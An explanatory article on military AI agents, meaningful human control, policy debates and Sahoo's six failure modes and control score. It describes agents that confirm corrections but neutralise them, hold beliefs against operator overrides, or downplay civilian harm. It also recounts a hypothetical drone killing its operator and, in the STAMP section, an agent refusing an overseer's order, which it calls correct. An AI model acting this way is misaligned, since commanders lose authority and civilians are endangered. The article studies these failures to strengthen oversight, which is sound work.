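# How autonomous military AI agents fail, and why their failures limit human control in combat

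## Military AI agents and the meaning of human control

Military AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal for an armed force over many steps, choosing their own actions and tools as they go. Armies and navies have used simpler automatic weapons for decades. A landmine explodes without anyone ordering it to, and a warship's missile defences can fire at an incoming missile without an order for each shot. Newer software can do much more, such as interpret an order, search for targets, draft a plan or pass parts of that plan to other software. Governments that buy these systems generally promise that people will stay in control of the use of force. Diplomats, lawyers and engineers have argued since 2013 about what that promise must mean, and the answer depends a good deal on the kind of system.

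### Three kinds of system

Some weapons carry software that selects and attacks targets after launch. One is the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that flies around an area until it finds a target to dive onto) that Russia deployed in February 2025. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the V2U can operate where jamming blocks radio control, and can reportedly complete an attack, from detection to impact, with no operator. The label "autonomous" deserves some caution because it comes from Ukrainian intelligence, the other side in the war. But the basic ability existed by the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself.

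A decision-support system recommends targets or plans, which a person accepts or rejects, and does not fire weapons itself. In the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, for example, software marks possible targets in drone and satellite imagery, and staff decide which ones to pass on for attack. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has over 300 AI projects in development, and that a sample of ten examined by congressional auditors included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

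The newest military AI agents use a language model to plan and delegate. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Engineers give the model a memory, a set of tools and a loop that feeds each result back into the model for the next step. In June 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, launched "Agent Network". Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. In its launch announcement, the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

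Unlike ordinary decision-support systems, agents of this type can choose which sources to consult and which tools to run, keep information from earlier sessions, and hand subtasks to other agents. The options they present may therefore depend on a long series of small choices that no person has reviewed. To a commander, the two kinds of system may look alike, because in both cases a list of options appears on a screen and a person picks one.

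As far as is publicly known, language models of this class do not yet control American weapons directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no public evidence that the Pentagon was using any frontier model (one of the most capable available) in an autonomous weapon. The dispute became public in February 2026, after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable to power such weapons, though he did not object to them in principle.

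### In, on and off the loop

The operator of one of these systems is whoever directs or supervises it during a mission. The operator's role is usually described by its relation to a decision loop. A person in the loop approves each attack. A person on the loop supervises the system, which proceeds unless that person vetoes. When people are off the loop, they take no part after launch. The Pentagon calls roughly the same arrangements semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapon systems.

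These labels describe how a machine is used at least as much as the machine itself. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and the drones can run a whole mission without help. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on how the military that fields it chooses to use it. If so, a commander could move the same drone from one category to another by changing an instruction, without any change that an inspector could see in the airframe.

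Every such arrangement is part of command and control, which means setting the aims of a military force and adjusting its actions as events unfold. Much of this work happens in contested conditions, where an enemy jams, deceives or attacks the sensors, links and software on which commanders depend. Two other problems can arise even when the equipment works as its makers intended. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when an analyst who has accepted forty sound recommendations approves the next one without checking it. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. For example, an image classifier that learned to spot tanks in summer fields may miss them under snow and netting. Planners should expect such shifts in war because enemies cause some of them deliberately,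 for instance by covering tanks with netting.

### From a slogan to two conditions

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons. In a 2013 paper on British policy, the group called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was important because, as Article 36 later explained, a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. Campaigners and many diplomats adopted the phrase, probably partly because it was so open to interpretation.

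Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three components of meaningful human control in a 2015 primer, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful; and design, testing and training together make effective control possible. They also compared new weapons with existing ones, many of which give the user little control after firing, and warned against a standard so strict that ordinary weapons would fail it. Under the third component, some of the control happens before launch, during testing and training, which not all campaigners welcomed.

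Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, gave the most developed account of meaningful human control in a 2018 paper. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. They adapted this theory into two conditions for human control of machines. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that any outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does.

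Suppose an officer sends a drone to destroy fuel trucks on a road, but it must not attack if civilians are close by. A bus full of refugees pulls in between two trucks. If the drone breaks off, its behaviour tracks the officer's reasons. If it matches the outlines of the trucks and attacks anyway, tracking fails, even if somebody is watching the video feed. Now suppose the engineers had assumed that an officer would check for civilians, while the officer had assumed that the software could recognise a bus. Tracing would then fail even if the road were clear of civilians, because nobody both understood the drone's limits and accepted the decision as theirs.

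Neither condition refers to distance, speed or a button. A weapon off the loop could in principle satisfy both, and a weapon whose operator approves every strike could still fail them. The conditions seem a real advance over counting how many times a person clicks "approve", but they set no threshold for how many of the officer's reasons a drone must respond to, or for how well an engineer must understand a model whose inner workings remain opaque to its own developers. Someone drafting a treaty or a test plan would still have to make them measurable.

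### What an operator needs

A more practical approach starts with the operator. To direct or stop a use of force, the operator needs an accurate understanding of the system, awareness of the situation, authority, and time.

The picture of the system is the operator's understanding of what the machine can do, what it is doing now and where it tends to go wrong. In the fuel-truck case, it includes knowing that the software cannot tell a bus from a lorry. Awareness of the situation means knowing who is on the road, whether the information about it is current and whether the enemy has tampered with that information. Authority means that the operator may refuse or abort, and that superiors will accept the decision. A sergeant who must justify every veto but no approval has mostly nominal authority. Time depends on the intervention window, which runs from the first sign of a fault to the last moment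 when anyone can stop its effect.

A surplus of one condition generally doesn't make up for the absence of another. An operator with ten minutes to intervene can't use them without knowing that something is wrong, and even a perfect understanding of the fault doesn't help after impact. But some tasks make the conditions easier to meet than others. In HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), discusses ship defences. Sailors supervise these systems without approving each shot because missiles arrive too fast. Gisel still considers the risk relatively limited, since the engagement takes place on the high seas and the incoming missiles have identifiable signatures. The crew therefore has few surprises to deal with in the little time it has.

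Agents that plan and delegate make these conditions harder to meet. Richard and colleagues argue that when agents are opaque, adapt and delegate, operators understand them less well, have less time to intervene and find supervision more demanding. They conclude that an operator's presence alone does not establish human oversight. They do not assess the problem in detail because, they say, evidence about supervision has to come from experiments on people as well as tests of software.

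### American and British policy

American policy mostly avoids the word "control" when it describes what people must do. The Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012 and updated it to its present form in January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. Judgment is broader than control. It covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and it does not require anyone to steer the weapon by hand. There is no agreed definition of "appropriate". US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment.

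The Directive regulates autonomous weapons mainly through testing and approval, and bans no category outright. Developers have to show that a weapon functions in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't finish within those limits must break off or ask the operator for more input. Senior officials review the covered systems before formal development and again before fielding, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive this review when the military need is urgent. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted in 2012 that the original text listed degraded communications, coding errors, cyber attacks and failures of human-machine interaction among the causes of unintended attacks.

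The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be hard to draw. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original formation. If it does, software determines which vehicles still count as part of the group a person chose.

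The Directive leaves a larger gap around systems like Agent Network. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and this exclusion appears to cover software that gives a commander options, even if those options are targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would bring the planning software under the Directive, but it would also greatly increase what the Pentagon has to review.

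On June 5, 2026, President Trump created an opportunity to settle this. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the Directive and ordered a new review every year. The deadline fell in early September, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where controllable means that people can monitor and correct a system.

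Senator Ruben Gallego worried about the first of these. In a letter to the Secretary a week later, Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also raised a less familiar danger, that an enemy might manipulate a poorly tested weapon into causing an incident on an ally's soil so that the ally would restrict American bases or overflights. Gallego gives no example of such an operation, but it is reasonable to ask the Pentagon about the risk.

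Congress may turn the Directive's central phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons. But the bill does not define this judgment, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so the law would keep the Directive's ambiguity.

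For a report of October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed one official from each of ten Pentagon AI projects about the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI. KJZZ reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Still, if nobody monitors a system after deployment, its operator will have trouble keeping an accurate picture of it.

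Britain's policy is as loosely worded as the American one. The Ministry of Defence promised in 2022 that there would be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The following year, a House of Lords committee asked for a firmer commitment to human control at every stage from design to deployment. The hard question in the British debate is whether a person must still select the targets. Under the ministry's wording, a person could arguably set the area, period and type of target, and leave the selection to software. The military case for this rests on speed and jamming, since a weapon that waits for confirmation is of little use once its communications link is lost. Critics reply that a person who no longer selects targets may not know enough about the attack to take responsibility for it.

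### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

The ICRC, which acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has called for a treaty since May 2021, when it recommended the binding rules set out in *Autonomous weapons*. Its March 2026 position would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). It would allow others only where no civilians are present, and would limit the types of target and the duration, scale and area of an operation. People would also have to supervise these weapons effectively and be able to intervene in time. This last requirement is fairly close to the four conditions of control, whereas the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves most of them unstated.

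States have debated the subject in Geneva for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Before the review conference of November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the parties instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Any accord could be binding or optional.

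Observers disagree about how to describe this outcome. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes it as the opening of formal negotiations, and quotes the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, who considered it a great achievement for disarmament. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The ICRC's reading fits the text better, because the word "elaborate" does not commit anyone to a treaty.

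Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. European Union diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

Supporters of a treaty argue partly from the law of war. Gisel points out that a soldier may surrender or be wounded after a weapon is activated but before it fires, and the software may fail to detect that the soldier is now legally protected. A radar-seeking munition may find a radar on a site that civilians also use. The ICRC also objects on moral grounds that a weapon aimed at people reduces them to sensor data and leaves an algorithm to decide who dies. Cordula Droege of the ICRC warns in The News International's *AI weapons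 could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* that regulation will be much harder once such weapons have spread.

Opponents of a binding treaty have reasons besides wanting freedom to act. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that at the previous review conference, in 2021, the American delegation argued that a non-binding text would help to clarify what existing law requires and promote responsible standards. Russia has traditionally refused to accept limits in advance. The White House also argues that AI can spare civilians by making attacks more precise, and that America's rivals are fielding autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. On this view, a treaty would mostly restrain states that already intended to act responsibly.

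The argument from precision is serious, but it does not rebut Gisel's. Better aim does not protect a soldier who surrenders after launch unless the software can also recognise the surrender. The worry about rivals seems harder for supporters to answer. If the same drone can run with or without a person in the loop, inspectors could not confirm compliance by examining it. They would need mission records, which few armed forces would willingly share.

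## Six failure modes that come from what makes agents useful

An operator can lose control of a military agent even when every part of it works as its makers intended. For example, an agent may misread a vaguely worded order because it uses context to fill in what the order leaves out. Fixing this is much harder than replacing a corroded connector on a drone, because the agent needs the same ability to follow orders given in plain language.

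### What makes a failure structural

A structural failure mode is a way of failing that follows from an ability the system needs for its job. Engineers can make such a failure rarer or limit the damage, but they can't eliminate it without removing the ability too. Structural failures aren't necessarily frequent, and they may be rarer than an ordinary defect, such as a coding error that shows up on every flight.

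Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long worked with the idea that hazards can arise from the way components interact, even when no single component has failed. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI agents in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. In one of their examples, an overseer correctly sees that an agent must stop, but the organisation takes so long to approve the stop command that the harm has already happened. They studied coding agents inside AI companies, but military headquarters also have approval procedures, which could cause the same delay.

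*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) makes a similar point about military agents built on language models. Armies want these agents for their initiative, skill at interpretation, pursuit of goals and memory. Davidovic argues that these same features move decisions from people to software, and concludes that some uses, such as merging sensor data for lethal operations, cannot meet the requirement for human judgment under current or foreseeable conditions. This strong conclusion depends partly on whether anyone can detect and reverse the shift during a mission.

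In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) tries to show how that could work. The paper ties six failures of control to six abilities of modern agents, proposes a way to measure each, and combines the measurements into a single score.

### Orders, corrections and beliefs

Agents that follow plain-language instructions can misread them. An order leaves out most of what the commander means, and the agent fills in the rest from its reports, its memory and the wording of the mission. It may do this at each step of planning, so a small early misreading can carry through to the final action. In an example from Davidovic, a commander thinks there is a hostage on one of several trucks and asks an agent to work out which. Older software could not take on this task mid-operation, because its goals had to be programmed beforehand. A language-model agent could compare the camera feeds, pick out a patch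 of blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and name a truck. But the commander may have wanted to know which trucks were safe to attack, and a best guess at the hostage's truck does not establish that the hostage isn't on one of the others.

In this case, the operator no longer understands the system accurately. The order was genuine and the agent acknowledged it, but nothing on the screen shows that the agent acted on a meaning the commander didn't intend. Sahoo proposes a test before deployment, in which a panel of operators writes sample orders and records what each one means. Evaluators then rate how far the agent's reading is from the intended meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract the average distance from 1. An average seems a poor choice here, because an agent that reads 95 out of 100 orders perfectly and gets five completely wrong still scores 0.95.

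An agent that can replan may accept a correction and then neutralise it. The planner treats the correction as one more constraint and searches for a plan that satisfies it while still serving the old goal. The best such plan may closely resemble the previous one. For example, a commander tells a surveillance agent to stop following a car that has parked outside a hospital. The agent confirms, drops the car from its tracking list, and sends a second drone to survey the hospital car park for "route security". The agent has not refused the order, but the commander has lost authority because the order no longer changes the outcome, and the confirmation message makes this hard to notice.

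Sahoo's correction impact ratio divides the change in behaviour that a correction produced by the change the operator intended. A ratio of 1 means the correction took full effect, and a ratio near 0 means the agent absorbed it with little effect. To pass certification, an agent would need a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and 0.6 for moderate ones. Deciding which behaviour to measure is difficult. In the hospital case, the ratio is 1 if it is based on the tracking list, but could be close to 0 if it is based on minutes of camera time spent on the car.

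In 2023, a story circulated that a drone in a simulated test had killed its operator to avoid an instruction to abort. Rickli and Knappe (2026) point out in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* that this was a thought experiment by the US Air Force. Absorbed corrections are less dramatic and probably more likely, since they require only a capable planner.

Because an agent can keep a running picture of the world, it can also hold beliefs that resist correction by its operator. A belief here is a stored estimate with a level of confidence. When an operator contradicts a belief, the agent may treat the operator's statement as one more piece of evidence and keep the belief because the other evidence outweighs it.

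For example, suppose an agent starts with even odds that a parked vehicle is a missile launcher. It then receives ten sensor reports, each of which doubles the odds, and arrives at 1,024 to 1. The operator knows from another source that the vehicle is a fuel tanker and enters this as a correction. Even if the agent treats the correction as strong evidence and cuts the odds by a factor of 20, they remain at 51 to 1, which is 98% confidence in a launcher. Now suppose all ten reports came from one faulty sensor, and the agent mistakenly counted each as independent evidence. It should have counted them once, which would have made the odds 2 to 1 before the correction and 1 to 10 after it.

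This failure takes away the operator's authority. It can also take away awareness of the situation if headquarters relies on the agent's picture and nobody has time to trace its source. Sahoo would require agents to record the source of every belief, report disagreements openly, and give way when an operator explicitly overrides them, unless giving way would break a built-in safety rule. The proposed measure, the epistemic divergence index, is the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any important question. For the vehicle above, the agent's confidence is 0.98 and the operator's is 0.05, a divergence of 0.93.

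However, a small divergence does not show that the operator is in control. Sahoo's measure would also record perfect agreement if operators copied the machine's view out of automation bias, or if an agent told them what they hoped to hear. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a possible failure of the second kind in *AI Decision Support Systems*, where targeting software might play down the expected harm to civilians when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission.

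### Small steps, long missions and groups

Because agents can use tools, a series of small actions can commit a force to a course that nobody chose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an analyst who asks targeting software for ways to strike a target, learns that the target is about to move, and asks for new options that use only forces already on station. The software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius, and officers weigh the extra risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes. In their account, people still make each decision. If the agent also had permission to reposition aircraft, release tankers and reserve munitions while the officers talked, each action would be minor and authorised. But once the aircraft with smaller munitions had turned for home, the officers could only choose between the large munition and no strike. They would have lost the time to intervene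 before they knew there was a decision to make.

Sahoo handles this with an irreversibility budget. Each action gets a score from 0 (such as reading a database) to 1 (such as transmitting an authorisation to release weapons). The agent adds up the scores as it goes, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, it must stop and ask. It must also show the commander which actions it plans next and how much they would add to the total. This is a sensible safeguard, but a simple sum is accurate only if the actions are independent. Sending away the tankers and sending away the aircraft, for example, may each be easy to reverse alone but not together.

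On long missions, an agent can work for hours without attention, so the operator's understanding of what it is doing goes out of date. For example, a logistics officer might review an agent's plan for a brigade's supply runs at six in the morning. By two in the afternoon, the agent has routed convoys around a damaged bridge, moved fuel between depots and cancelled one delivery. The officer, still thinking of the morning's plan, orders the northern convoy to wait, which halts the only trucks now carrying ammunition. The officer had the authority and time to intervene, but no longer understood what the agent was doing. Article 36 (2016) similarly argued that longer independent operation reduces control over weapons in general, because people and objects move and the commander's intent may change.

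The corresponding measure is the number of minutes since the last synchronisation. At each synchronisation checkpoint, the agent sends a summary of its beliefs, plans and commitments for the operator to confirm. If a checkpoint passes without confirmation, the agent may take only reversible actions. Elapsed time is easy to measure but tracks the problem only loosely, since more can change in two minutes of fighting than in a quiet hour. Sahoo therefore adds checkpoints whenever the agent's state has changed a lot.

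The last failure spreads through a group. Agents that coordinate have to estimate which of their neighbours' messages are reliable. In a patrol of uncrewed boats, for example, one boat might receive a corrupted position and swerve. Its neighbours would classify it as compromised and become stricter about which messages they accept. They would then reject some genuine commands that the operator relays through the patrol, which would make them look compromised to the boats further out, and those boats would become stricter in turn. Although each boat responds reasonably to the evidence it has, the combined effect is to cut the operator off from boats that had no fault to begin with, and this may happen too fast for anyone to diagnose the cause and restore control of the group.

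Sahoo proposes that agents report a neighbour behaving oddly to the operator and leave their own defences unchanged. Sahoo also proposes measuring group coherence, the fraction of agents that both respond correctly to a test command and behave consistently with their last confirmed orders. This failure remains hypothetical in war. According to Rickli and Knappe, as of April 2026 nobody had documented a combat attack by a swarm that coordinated itself and chose targets without central direction.

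### A single score for control

Sahoo converts the six measures to a common scale on which 1 means full control and 0 means none. The scores for reading instructions and group coherence are already on that scale. The formula divides the correction ratio by a target and caps the result at 1. For belief divergence, irreversibility and time since synchronisation, it divides the current value by the maximum allowed and subtracts the result from 1. The control quality score is the lowest of the six numbers.

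This score determines how much freedom the agents keep. Above 0.8 they operate normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8 the commander adds checkpoints and sends more test commands, which are small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4 they may hold position and protect themselves, but need permission for any other action. Below 0.2 they enter a safe state, for example by returning to base or powering down. Software outside the agents enforces these restrictions by removing tools, so the agents can't get around them by replanning.

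Taking the minimum is defensible because an average could hide a complete loss of authority behind five good numbers. But the score then ignores every measure except the weakest, so a mission with one problem can get the same 0.58 as a mission with six.

The thresholds also conflict. The commander's dashboard warns about the irreversibility budget when less than 30% of it remains. But once an agent has spent more than 40% of its budget, the overall score falls below 0.6, and the scheme freezes the budget and allows only reversible actions. A budget of 5.0 is therefore in effect a budget of 2.0, and the commander will never see the warning unless somebody lifts the restriction.

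An operator also has to watch the dashboard. Davidovic doubts that people can oversee agents like these in real time without help from another AI system. Sahoo accepts that the load on operators needs study and suggests that AI might handle routine monitoring. The operator would then need to accurately understand both the monitoring AI and the agents.

### Eight drones over a river crossing

Sahoo illustrates the scheme with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing. They synchronise every 15 minutes, and each has an irreversibility budget of 5.0. The figures are invented and do not come from a simulation.

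At minute 23 an enemy introduces false sensor data that suggest a valuable target near the crossing. Three drones incorporate the data, and their beliefs move away from the commander's. The commander schedules more checkpoints and sends the three a test command. At minute 28 the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but redirects only 40% of its sensor time, which gives a correction ratio of 0.4. The score drops to 0.58, and every drone is limited to reversible actions. At minute 33 the commander resets the third drone's beliefs about the target to neutral and makes it rebuild them from verified sources. After a scheduled synchronisation at minute 45, the score is back at 0.86 and normal operations resume.

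| Normalised measure | Alert below | Minute 0 | Minute 23 | Minute 28 | Minute 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of instructions | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Effect of corrections | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Agreement of beliefs | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Irreversibility budget left | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Freshness of synchronisation | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
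| Group coherence | 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Control score** | | **0.92** | **0.64** | **0.58** | **0.71** |

The arithmetic uses inconsistent targets. At the start, a correction ratio of 0.92 becomes a normalised value of 0.92, which implies a target of 1.0. At minute 28, a ratio of 0.4 becomes 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. At minute 33 the target is 1.0 again. If the target were 1.0 throughout, the normalised value and the score at minute 28 would both be 0.40, the lowest score at which drones may still take reversible actions. The rules would then have confined the whole group to holding position if the third drone had moved 39% of its sensor time instead of 40%.

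Under the lower target, a drone that carries out 60% of a moderate order gets a perfect 1.0 for its response. One could defend that target because 0.6 is the pass mark for moderate corrections.

The table shows that the score fell to 0.58 because of the divergence in beliefs, although Sahoo attributes the drop to the absorbed correction. If the third drone's beliefs had matched the commander's and it had still ignored 60% of the order, the score would have been 0.67. The commander would have stepped up monitoring, and the drones would have kept their freedom to act. The dashboard's warning about corrections would not have gone off either, because it is triggered only below 0.6. This is a problem for a scheme whose most original measure is the correction ratio.

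The recovery to 0.86 at minute 45 has a different problem. Spent irreversibility can only accumulate, so the budget measure can't rise above 0.71 unless someone enlarges the budget. The score is the lowest of the measures, so it can't rise above 0.71 either. For the score to reach 0.86, the commander would have to raise the drone's budget from 5.0 to about 10.4. The rules allow commanders to replenish budgets, but the scenario doesn't mention anyone doing so.

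Group coherence stays at 1.0 even while one of the eight drones is disobeying its last order. By Sahoo's definition, it should be 7/8, or 0.875. Correcting this would not change the score here, but it shows how coarse the measure is for a small group. If two of the eight drones ignored their orders, coherence would be 0.75, still above the alert level.

These errors all look fixable, but the scenario is the only demonstration of the scheme, and the drones' permitted actions in it depend on a target that changes without explanation.

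### The same mission with the link cut

The scenario assumes that the commander can always reach the drones. Suppose instead that jamming cuts the link just after a successful synchronisation, and that the commander has set a limit of 30 minutes between synchronisations. The synchronisation measure is then 1 − t/30, where t is the number of minutes since the link failed. If the other measures hold steady, the score falls below 0.6 after 12 minutes, and the drones can no longer take irreversible actions. It falls below 0.4 after 18 minutes, when they lose nearly all freedom to act, and below 0.2 after 24 minutes, when they enter the safe state.

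The commander can't see any of this. Headquarters can use a clock to predict which level the drones should have reached, but can't confirm that they have reached it. Most of the other measures also lose their meaning. No ratio can be calculated for a correction that never arrives, and a drone can't compare its beliefs with those of an operator it can't hear. A timer and a running total of irreversible actions are about all that still works on board. They may work well as a fail-safe, but they enforce a decision the commander made before losing contact.

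A 30-minute limit is also too short for ordinary use. With checkpoints every 15 minutes, the synchronisation measure would fall to 0.5 just before each one. The drones would spend the last three minutes of every cycle under restrictions, and each dip below 0.6 would trigger the mandatory incident review that Sahoo prescribes. Keeping the score at 0.8 or above between checkpoints would require a limit of at least 75 minutes, but then the score would restrict the drones only after 30 minutes of silence. The separate rule about missed checkpoints would already have restricted them at minute 15, so the score would add little.

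No one has calibrated these thresholds. *The Controllability Trap* is a conceptual paper without experiments, though laboratory tests of general-purpose models have examined some of the mechanisms it describes. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration and that an enemy might attack them. No one knows whether missions that score 0.58 go wrong more often than missions that score 0.71. Until someone finds out, the score is better understood as a proposal for what to record than as a measure of control.

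### How new the failures are

Sahoo writes that each of the six abilities introduces a failure with no analogue in traditional military automation. But the paper's summary lists a limited analogue for irreversible steps and a partial one for the operator's outdated picture, and describes only the other four failures as entirely new.

At least two of those four failures have precedents in older systems. The clearest precedent is for the failure that spreads through a group. On 6 May 2010, as Rickli and Knappe recount, feedback between automated trading programs amplified a sudden fall in American share prices, and about $1 trillion in market value temporarily disappeared. This happened because the programs reacted to one another faster than people could step in, and it didn't require language models or beliefs about other programs.

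Sahoo also writes that a pre-programmed system cannot absorb a correction, but the Boeing 737 MAX is a counterexample. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, flight-control software acted on a false reading from a single sensor and pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots trimmed it back up, the software pushed it down again. Military automation has also misclassified targets, as when Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Misreading instructions is the most plausibly new failure, at least for machines, because a drone that follows fixed waypoints doesn't have to interpret language, though human subordinates have always misread orders.

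Boeing could rewrite the logic that kept reactivating the software, so that the system compared two sensors and no longer repeated the command without limit. The aircraft lost nothing it needed. When an agent neutralises corrections, the failure is structural. There is no equivalent code to rewrite, because the behaviour comes from the planning that makes the agent useful. Sahoo's claim therefore seems too strong about the failures but closer to the truth about their causes. The market crash is an exception among the older failures. Those programs were built to react quickly to other traders, so regulators left that ability in place and introduced automatic pauses in trading. Such pauses may be a better model for controlling groups of agents than anything in traditional weapons testing.

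### A taxonomy from systems safety

Sahoo's list starts from what agents can do, while *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) starts from the structure of control. It uses STAMP, a method the engineer Nancy Leveson set out for safety-critical industries, and STPA, the method's technique for finding hazards. STAMP describes any supervised system as a loop in which a controller sends commands through an actuator to a process, and a sensor returns information about the result.

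In this framework, a controller can make four kinds of unsafe error. It can fail to give a command when one is necessary, give a command when it would cause harm, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or too short a period. Analysts then examine each part of the control loop for possible causes of each error. The controller may have bad decision rules or a mistaken model of the process. The process may not carry out the command, the actuator may be slow, and the sensor may return false or late information.

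Barrett and colleagues tried this on a hypothetical agent that reads private chats for an intelligence agency and flags possible bomb plots. Several of the failures they found resemble Sahoo's. In one, the agent obeys instructions only when they don't interfere with its other goals, which is close to a neutralised correction. In another, the overseers' model of the agent is out of date.

The example of a resisted correction is more troubling. The overseers tell the agent to flag every message that contains a certain term, but the agent has learned that this would bury the analysts in false alarms, and it does not comply. The agent is right, and forcing it to comply would make the analysts more likely to miss a real plot. Sahoo's rule that agents must yield to an explicit override would produce the worse result here, and the belief measure would count the agent's accuracy as a loss of control.

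There is still a good case for the rule, because overseers usually can't tell in the moment whether the agent has spotted something they missed or has accepted false data. The river scenario shows what happens when the data is false. But the example shows that human control doesn't always lead to good outcomes, and a high control score guarantees only control.

The loop also reveals failures that begin with people, which Sahoo's six leave out. An organisation may depend on an agent so heavily that nobody is willing to switch it off. Managers may relax safeguards after a long period without accidents, even though the record was partly luck. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add the gradual loss of skill among analysts who defer to software every day. None of these failures would change any of Sahoo's measures, though deference to the software would tend to improve the one for beliefs.

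However, Barrett and colleagues exclude interactions among several agents, so their analysis omits the failure that spreads through a group. They also have no separate category for small steps that add up, which would show up mainly as a command that came too late. They describe their table as non-exhaustive, and like Sahoo they worked through an invented case, so neither taxonomy has evidence about how often its failures occur. Sahoo's list is easier to turn into instruments on a commander's screen, but the loop is probably a better place to start for planning tests or investigating an accident, since it directs attention to the staff and procedures around the agent.

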